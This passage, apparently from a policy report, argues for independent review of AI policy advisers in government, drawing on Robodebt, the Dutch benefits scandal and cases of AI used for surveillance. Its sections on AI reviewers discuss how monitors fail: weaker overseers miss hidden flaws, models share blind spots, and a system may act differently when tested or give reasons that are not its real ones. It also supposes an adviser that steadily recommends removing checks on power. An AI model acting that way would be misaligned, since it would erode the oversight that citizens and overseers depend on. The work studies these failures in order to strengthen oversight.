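Some political scientists doubt what the indices show. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng pointed out that experts who constantly hear about democratic decline may start giving lower marks for the same conduct. They looked at indicators that leave less room for opinion, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and attacks on journalists. These showed little global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators cover only part of democracy and can miss subtler methods of undermining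 it. The researchers also said they had found little evidence of experts becoming harsher over time.

One country can decline steeply while the world average stays flat, so this dispute does not settle what operators should think about their own country. It does affect whether they would notice a decline. Hungary's government kept winning elections until 2026, but those wins alone could equally have meant that it was popular, so election results would have given no clear warning for 16 years. Expert ratings fell earlier, but a minister who dislikes a rating can say that the experts are biased, and Little and Meng's work gives him a respectable reason to say so. A ledger would be harder to dismiss, because he can check for himself whether the regulator still works in a separate building under a head he cannot remove.

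### AI systems that already help authoritarian practices

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They traced each one from the original idea to its current use, looking for features that help a government coerce people or escape oversight. None of the six gives general policy advice, but several show how a useful tool can become a means of control.

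In some cases the rulers wanted this result. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities use a police platform that combines biometric, medical and location data and explicitly targets Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The system has advanced cameras, but investigators found that it used simple fixed rules to determine whom to detain.

Moscow's Sfera began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting, and that they also arrested past protesters pre-emptively before large holidays. A 2022 Russian law restricts the use of biometric data but exempts the police and security services. Passengers who accepted a quicker way to pay had no say in this later use. The authorities may have planned it from the start or thought of it afterwards, but they made the arrests deliberately.

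The case of Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates, is closer to drift. It sells to businesses, homeowners' associations and police forces in more than 6,000 cities. Federal agencies can get around state laws because its users share data informally. Officers must record a reason for each search, but many write something so vague that auditors learn nothing from it. No single organisation chose to build a national system for tracking cars, and none is clearly responsible for it. A ledger kept by one ministry would not show this, because the data belongs to thousands of separate customers.

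Having a person approve each result may not help. Israel's military said analysts verified the targets its Lavender system identified in Gaza, but investigative reports described analysts who spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only whether it was male. Although this was a deliberate military operation and not a drift into authoritarian rule, it shows how automation bias and time pressure can make human review a formality.

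Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, but tests found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens. After a series of audits, officials abandoned it, citing data showing that it performed worse than the existing method. Sania and colleagues recommend setting limits on acceptable performance before a trial starts, which makes it easier for officials to cancel a project without embarrassment.

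They expected the harmful features to depend on the type of government, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, including in AI systems that were not especially advanced. But they chose kinds of systems that researchers already associated with authoritarian uses, and they did not study features that might counter those uses. Six cases chosen this way can show how the harm happens but not how often. None of the six involved a government becoming authoritarian because nobody noticed what its AI system was recommending.

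### When a state needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI replaces that work in the longer term, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. In particular, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

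Suppose a state collects 120 billion euros a year, of which 72 billion comes from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce costs it 3 billion a month. If wages bring in only 12 billion and AI companies pay most of the rest, the same strike costs half a billion a month. The workers have the same legal rights in both cases, but the government has much less reason to negotiate in the second.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and stop this by arguing that each system affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence public opinion and the law, which then makes further replacement easier. The economy may also be growing, so the usual figures look good. An adviser could speed this up by recommending automation one department at a time. The four measures would be easier to abuse if software had replaced the clerks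 who might have refused an improper request or told a journalist about it.

States with large oil revenues offer a rough test because they also depend less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Existing institutions may therefore matter more than the source of a state's money, which would make it more important not to weaken them before that source changes.

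Critics can also point out that pensioners mostly do no paid work but have great political influence because they vote, so people can protect their interests without economic power. But a vote counts only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and at present these are people, who can refuse an order to ignore it. The claim about speed is even weaker. No state yet gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, voters will have time to react. Kulveit and colleagues also warn of possible human extinction, which would require many more steps than the loss of free elections in one country.

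AI could also strengthen free societies. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025) start from the idea that liberty needs a balance between a capable state and a society strong enough to control it. They think AI could upset this balance either by giving the state too much power over people or by making private groups so powerful that the state can no longer govern. Refusing to use AI would not necessarily make a state better at protecting liberty, because the state might become too weak to enforce anyone's rights.

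Some experimental evidence supports the hopeful side. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI system write statements that groups of British people with different political opinions could all support. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was modest, and nobody in the experiment held power over anyone else, so the result is weak evidence of what a ministry would do with the same system.

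AI may help more by reducing the time it takes to monitor the government. If an expert needs a day to read a regulation and work out who gains power from it, 30 measures take six working weeks, and few newspapers or opposition parties can spare an expert for that long. A language model could draft the whole ledger in an afternoon, and the expert could check it in a few days. This works only if the government publishes its measures and the people checking them have a model that the ministry does not control.

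## Set up independent review that can stop a policy

Someone who finds a dangerous pattern in the ledger of powers still needs a way to stop the next measure. Independent reviewers are people who did not build or commission the system and do not depend on those who did. An overseer who sets up the review has to decide what reviewers can do about a problem they find, because warnings alone have failed before.

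### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple software that took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits, even though her reports were correct.

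In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 nevertheless said that the scheme needed no new legislation. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on the debts, had complained to the head of her department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but a Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the investigators. The Ombudsman's report criticised how the department treated people but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited it to defend the scheme.

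Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, did address the law. In five cases in 2017 he ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted his rulings for those five people but kept using averaging for everyone else. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body, but the department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level. The government did not reappoint him when his term ended that September. It gave up the practice only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. In its 2021 judgment on a settlement, the court found that the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected 751 million of it.

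The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, used a risk-scoring system to help choose which claims to check, and its staff often treated small mistakes as fraud. They read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid 100 euros of her own share might have to repay a benefit of 10,000. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation in August 2017, also without success. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, had the power to end the all-or-nothing rule but upheld it until October 2019.

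The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the compensation programme had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. *When is a decision automated?* reports that more than a thousand children went into care as a result of the accusations, even though the risk-scoring system did not take the decisions itself.

Many people in both countries noticed the problem. The lawyers had the facts but worked for the people they were warning. The ombudsmen were independent and could publish their findings, but they could only recommend changes. Carney could cancel debts, but only one at a time. The Council of State had enough power to stop the policy but used it to support the tax authority, so giving a reviewer that power doesn't guarantee that a bad policy will be stopped.

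An AI policy adviser could be harder to stop than Robodebt because its harm may produce no obvious victims. People who received Robodebt letters knew what they had earned, so they could tell when a debt was wrong. No one is notified when newspapers become more cautious or a regulator loses its independence, so reviewers can't wait for complaints.

### Who reviews, what they see and what they can stop

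A minister who chooses the reviewer can get the answer he wants without asking anyone to lie. Suppose five qualified experts each have an independent, even chance of objecting to a measure, and the minister knows their views. The chance that he can find at least one who will not object is 31 in 32. A conflict-of-interest check would find nothing wrong, since the expert gives an honest opinion. If someone draws the reviewer at random instead, the chance of getting one who will not object falls to one half.

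It is better for parliament to appoint the reviewers than for the minister to do so, but a governing party with a large majority can fill every seat, as Fidesz did on Hungary's media council. Requiring the opposition's agreement prevents this but risks deadlock. If the parties have not agreed after, say, 60 days, reviewers could be drawn at random from a list of qualified people. Reviewers also need fixed terms and a budget that the ministry cannot cut. Carney's case suggests that their terms should not be renewable, because someone who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

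Reviewers need access to the adviser's objective, its data, the model and its standing instructions, its past advice, and the options it rejected. Governments are most likely to forget the rejected options. Suppose the adviser faced 40 choices between a measure that kept an outside check on the government and one that removed it, and it recommended removal 34 times. Each of those 34 recommendations might look sensible on its own, and reviewers would need the rejected options to see that the adviser could have recommended keeping the check every time.

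Some of this material will be secret for good reasons, so some reviewers will need security clearance. The government should not be able to choose reviewers by refusing clearance to anyone it dislikes.

**Timing.** A review before launch can examine the model but not its advice. Before any measure that transfers a power takes effect, reviewers should therefore examine that measure too. Once a year they should also compare the country with its condition before the first such measure, which is the only one of these reviews aimed directly at slow drift.

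Reviewers should be able to publish without the ministry's permission. Carney's rulings might have ended Robodebt two years earlier if they had been published and other claimants' lawyers had been able to cite them. The opposition should get the reviewers' report on the same day as the minister. The ministry can ask reviewers to remove secret details, but it should have to give its reasons in public.

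Reviewers make mistakes, and anyone who could permanently block an elected government's policies would hold a new unchecked power. Suppose 10 of the adviser's 200 measures a year are harmful. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of these and wrongly object to 5 per cent of the rest will stop 8 harmful measures and 9 or 10 sound ones. If the reviewers had a permanent veto, the country would lose those sound measures, whereas a power to suspend measures for 60 days would only delay them.

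Parliament could end a suspension early by an open vote. A government with a majority could override the reviewers every time, so the review is a weak defence against a ruler who wants authoritarian powers. It works much better against unintended drift, because ministers can't override a public objection without learning what it is. For real emergencies, the law could let a measure start at once and lapse after 30 days unless the reviewers or parliament agree to continue it.

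A milder form of review requires officials to respond to reviewers but doesn't let the reviewers suspend a policy. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, proposes standing citizens' assemblies to advise on AI regulation. Regulators would have to adopt an assembly's recommendations or publicly justify rejecting them. The draft cites Taiwan, which asked 447 randomly chosen people how to deal with fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. But Taiwan's government wanted the assembly's advice. The Dutch tax authority, which refused to compensate parents, could have met the same requirement by explaining its refusal, without compensating them.

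### What the existing rules cover

Four governments or unions of governments have rules or bodies that an overseer might hope to rely on, but none of these lets an outside reviewer stop a policy that an AI system recommended.

| Place | Who reviews | Can the reviewer stop the system? | In force? | Does it cover policy advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Experts chosen by the department | No | Yes | No, except voluntarily |
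| United States | Someone in the same agency | No | Yes | Only if the agency treats it as high-impact |
| European Union | The public body that uses the system | Its own staff must be able to | From December 2027 | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| United Kingdom | An outside advisory panel | No | Running as a pilot | Only as advice |

Canada has the most detailed procedure. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments rate each system's likely impact from 1 to 4. At level 2 and above, experts must review the system before launch, and the department must publish their review or a plain summary. The *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed this publication rule during an earlier revision of the directive.

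The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends giving reviewers access to the model where possible, along with documents on its data, its source code and the other models the developers considered. It suggests allowing one to three months, and warns departments against reviewing each other's systems, since each might be lenient with the other. But the department picks the reviewers, may pay them and can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason. Their report goes to the senior official who runs the programme. In the directive's 2023 text, a level 4 system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, so the power to refuse it lies outside the department but still within the government.

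The larger gap is that the directive does not cover AI systems that support policy decisions. For these, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* asks departments only to consider complying voluntarily. The process required for a system that recommends refusing one family's benefit is therefore optional for one that recommends abolishing the benefit. The directive also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit, so it would not bind the closest Canadian equivalent of the Dutch tax authority.

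In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, has governed federal agencies' use of AI since April 2025. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must assess its effects and have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The official who decides whether to accept the risk must see the reviewer's comments but can accept it despite objections. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. However, the agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can exempt small pilots and waive requirements, for example if they would unacceptably impede critical operations.

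AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on things like civil liberties, access to services or public safety. Gemini could meet this definition when the transport department uses it to draft regulations. But the memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and neither drafting regulations nor advising on policy is among them. An agency can also say that the AI's output was only one of several things it considered, and officials who rely too heavily on an AI adviser would probably believe this.

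Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the previous administration's rules required an evaluation by the chief AI officer or an advisory board. She compared four agencies' plans for complying with the new rules. Two did not disclose whether they had granted any waivers. The other two did not expect to need any, and one of those was still working out its waiver process. A study she cites found that agencies verifiably carried out fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required by earlier federal rules on AI. Since a rule can exist without anyone following it, an overseer should ask for the completed review.

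The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The body that uses the system carries out this assessment itself. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it or switch it off, and must understand the danger of automation bias. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges and systems intended to influence how people vote, but not systems that advise ministers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the Act and comparable frameworks mostly address harm to individuals and offer few tools for assessing harm to institutions.

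Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met in March 2026. Its members come from outside the Government Digital Service, and it can advise ministers on general questions as well as help individual projects. But its chair writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that it is "not a governance body" and cannot assure anyone that public bodies are using AI responsibly. She also reports that the panel has found it hard to test language models when a public body has no set of questions with known correct answers. Testing policy advice is even harder, because the right answer may not be known for years.

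Data protection law helps even less with policy advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes guidance from July 2025 that requires human assessors to consider relevant factors besides the algorithm's output. In February 2026, Britain replaced its general ban on wholly automated decisions that have significant effects with a more permissive system of safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Both sets of rules protect people from automated decisions about them. When a minister signs a regulation, a person has made the decision, and the rules do not cover how the minister reached it.

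An overseer can still use the Canadian guide as a model for reviewing a policy adviser, but she would need to add reviewers the department does not choose, regular review of the advice after launch, and the power to suspend measures.

### Can a second AI do the reviewing?

A second AI system can read everything behind 200 measures a year, which is too much for a few reviewers, and it could argue against the adviser's recommendations in front of the officials who decide.

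Researchers have tested this arrangement using debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote passages, which software checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Hearing from a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, helped less. Julian Michael and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 with human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing one adviser.

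An opponent helps because it has a reason to point out what the other side left out. In the benefit example, a second system arguing for random audits would have good reason to mention the error rate of the linked databases. But the debaters in these experiments argued about fixed answers. If one system defends linked databases and the other defends random audits, neither has a reason to suggest the best option, which was to have a caseworker contact people before suspending their payments.

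Later results are more mixed. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. But it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about Covid-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 10 per cent overall compared with a single adviser, and it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics.

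The comparison with a single adviser also overstates the benefit of debate. That adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, which makes it far worse than any a ministry would keep. If a real adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, officials who always accept its advice will be right more often than Khan's judges were. Debate is worth having to catch the other 5 per cent, but only if it doesn't lead officials to reject too much good advice.

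A reviewer weaker than the adviser may also fail. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker AI would successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 91 per cent. By their estimate, the overseer would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 per cent when it had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. Finding a slant hidden in a long regulation may be more like finding the flaw in code.

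### Why two reviewers can make the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of harmful recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of harmful recommendations fall in a blind spot they share, perhaps because both learned from data that ignore press freedom. To miss 20 per cent overall, each must miss one ninth of the remaining 90 per cent. Together they miss

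0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11,

or 11 per cent, nearly three times as many. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 10.1 per cent, and a hundred more could never bring it below 10. A third reviewer who also misses 20 per cent, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would reduce it to 2.2 per cent.

With the shared blind spot, the reviewers also disagree on fewer of the harmful recommendations, 18 per cent compared with 32 per cent when their mistakes are independent. A minister could easily take their greater agreement for greater reliability.

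Language models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A government that buys the best model as its adviser and the second-best as its reviewer may therefore get less protection than it expects, because the two are likely to make similar mistakes.

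These studies used test questions with known answers, so they do not measure how often models would share a mistake about policy. A ministry can measure that by giving both systems briefs with deliberate flaws and counting how many flaws both miss. With 400 such briefs, independent reviewers would both miss about 16, while reviewers with the shared blind spot would both miss about 44. With only 50, the expected counts are 2 and between 5 and 6, so chance could easily hide the difference.

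People with different training, sources and interests are more likely to make different mistakes. In his essay *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Ozzie Gooen suggests that leaders take advice from AI systems while separate auditors use AI to check the leaders. He argues that people and AI systems also fail in different ways, so few tricks would fool both. Restricted AI systems could flag misconduct without having any power to act, and sensitive decisions could need approval from both a person and an AI system. He hopes these arrangements could make an organisation honest 99.99 per cent of the time.

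Nobody could confirm that figure from a government's ordinary work. An auditor would have to see about 30,000 decisions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions. At 200 measures a year, that would take 150 years. Using test cases would be quicker, but a system can behave differently in tests than in real use.

Gooen accepts that flawed tools could do more harm than no tools if people trusted them too much, and he wants auditors with "an adversarial mandate". A reader objected that ministers now depend on thousands of officials, who can keep truly horrible ideas from taking effect. Gooen replied that large bureaucracies don't generally behave better than small ones, and that he wants to add AI to existing institutions, perhaps with more people in government than before. The objection still matters for a ministry that buys an AI reviewer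 to save on staff. Internal lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands failed to stop the policies they warned about, but their written warnings were available to later inquiries.

Automated review still requires scarce human time because, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, a person must at some stage understand and trust the system that does the checking. An AI reviewer is therefore most useful for choosing which 20 of 200 measures people should examine closely. People should also examine some measures chosen at random to find out what the AI reviewer overlooks.

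### Records, several suppliers and limits on autonomy

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that institutions keep a decision record whenever they use AI. It would contain the inputs, the versions of the model and its instructions, the sources the system retrieved, the tools it used, its intermediate steps and its uncertainty. Reviewers should be able to search these records across many cases.

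A record is more useful if reviewers can run the case again, because a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. In the benefit example, reviewers could raise the software's error rate from 2 to 3 per cent and ask for a new recommendation. At 3 per cent, random audits are better than linked databases by 10 million euros. If the adviser still recommends linked databases, its advice probably doesn't depend on the savings it cited. Reviewers can run this test only if the operators have kept the old model, so the contract with the supplier should require that it be kept.

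The same draft recommends that governments avoid depending on one supplier. They should require common technical standards, keep control of their data and be able to switch models without rebuilding their systems. This makes it practical to drop an adviser that fails a review. If the whole ministry would stop working without the adviser, reviewers could not in practice suspend it. A second supplier's system can also offer a second opinion, but this is less useful because the two systems tend to make some of the same mistakes. Giving the second system different data, such as complaints and court records, and telling it to look for objections may help more than using a different supplier.

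The draft would also limit how far AI systems in government can act on their own, with stricter safeguards as their role grows. Using AI for internal research memos would need fewer safeguards than using it to recommend prison sentences. A system that drafts text with legal force would need an outside audit or permission before anyone used it. On the scale of influence described earlier, this requirement would start at the drafting level, before the level where measures take effect without a signature. That would make it stricter than any of the four existing arrangements.

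The draft does not report a trial of any of these proposals. It describes the right degree of autonomy as an open question and predicts that economic pressure will push toward more of it. One example of that pressure is the Emirati government's target of at least halving the time needed for operations and strategies. A ministry under such a target will find signatures and outside audits inconvenient, so parliament, not the ministry, should set the limits.

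### Expiry dates

A measure with a fixed end date expires unless its supporters win a new vote to keep it. The reviewers also get another chance to object.

Governments often extend emergency powers that were meant to be temporary. The United States passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, with 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was initially meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. France extended its 2015 state of emergency six times, then wrote versions of some of the powers into ordinary law. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

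Some temporary powers do end, as most of those in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 did within about two years. These cases are all prominent, so they don't give a general rate of renewal, but they suggest that temporary powers are easier to end when the danger clearly passes. Crime never disappears, so an adviser that aims to reduce it will always be able to argue for renewal.

Expiry dates can still do some good when renewal is likely. If parliament renews a measure 90 per cent of the time, the measure has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five votes. If renewal becomes a formality and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

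They also correct the outdated baseline that misled officials in the example of the four cost-cutting measures. When a measure comes up for renewal, officials have to compare the country as it is now with the country without that measure. Restoring one check would prevent 8,000 misuses of records a year, worth 160 million euros, and give up a saving of only 10 million. Restoring a second would prevent 1,600 misuses, worth 32 million. Restoring a third would prevent 320, worth 6.4 million, which is less than the saving. Officials who did the arithmetic honestly would let two measures lapse and keep the other two, the best result available in that example.

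The reviewers should do this arithmetic using their own count of the misuses, not the ministry that gained the powers or the adviser that recommended them. Parliament could also set the expiry dates a few months after the next election, so that the people voting on renewal are not always the ones who granted the powers.
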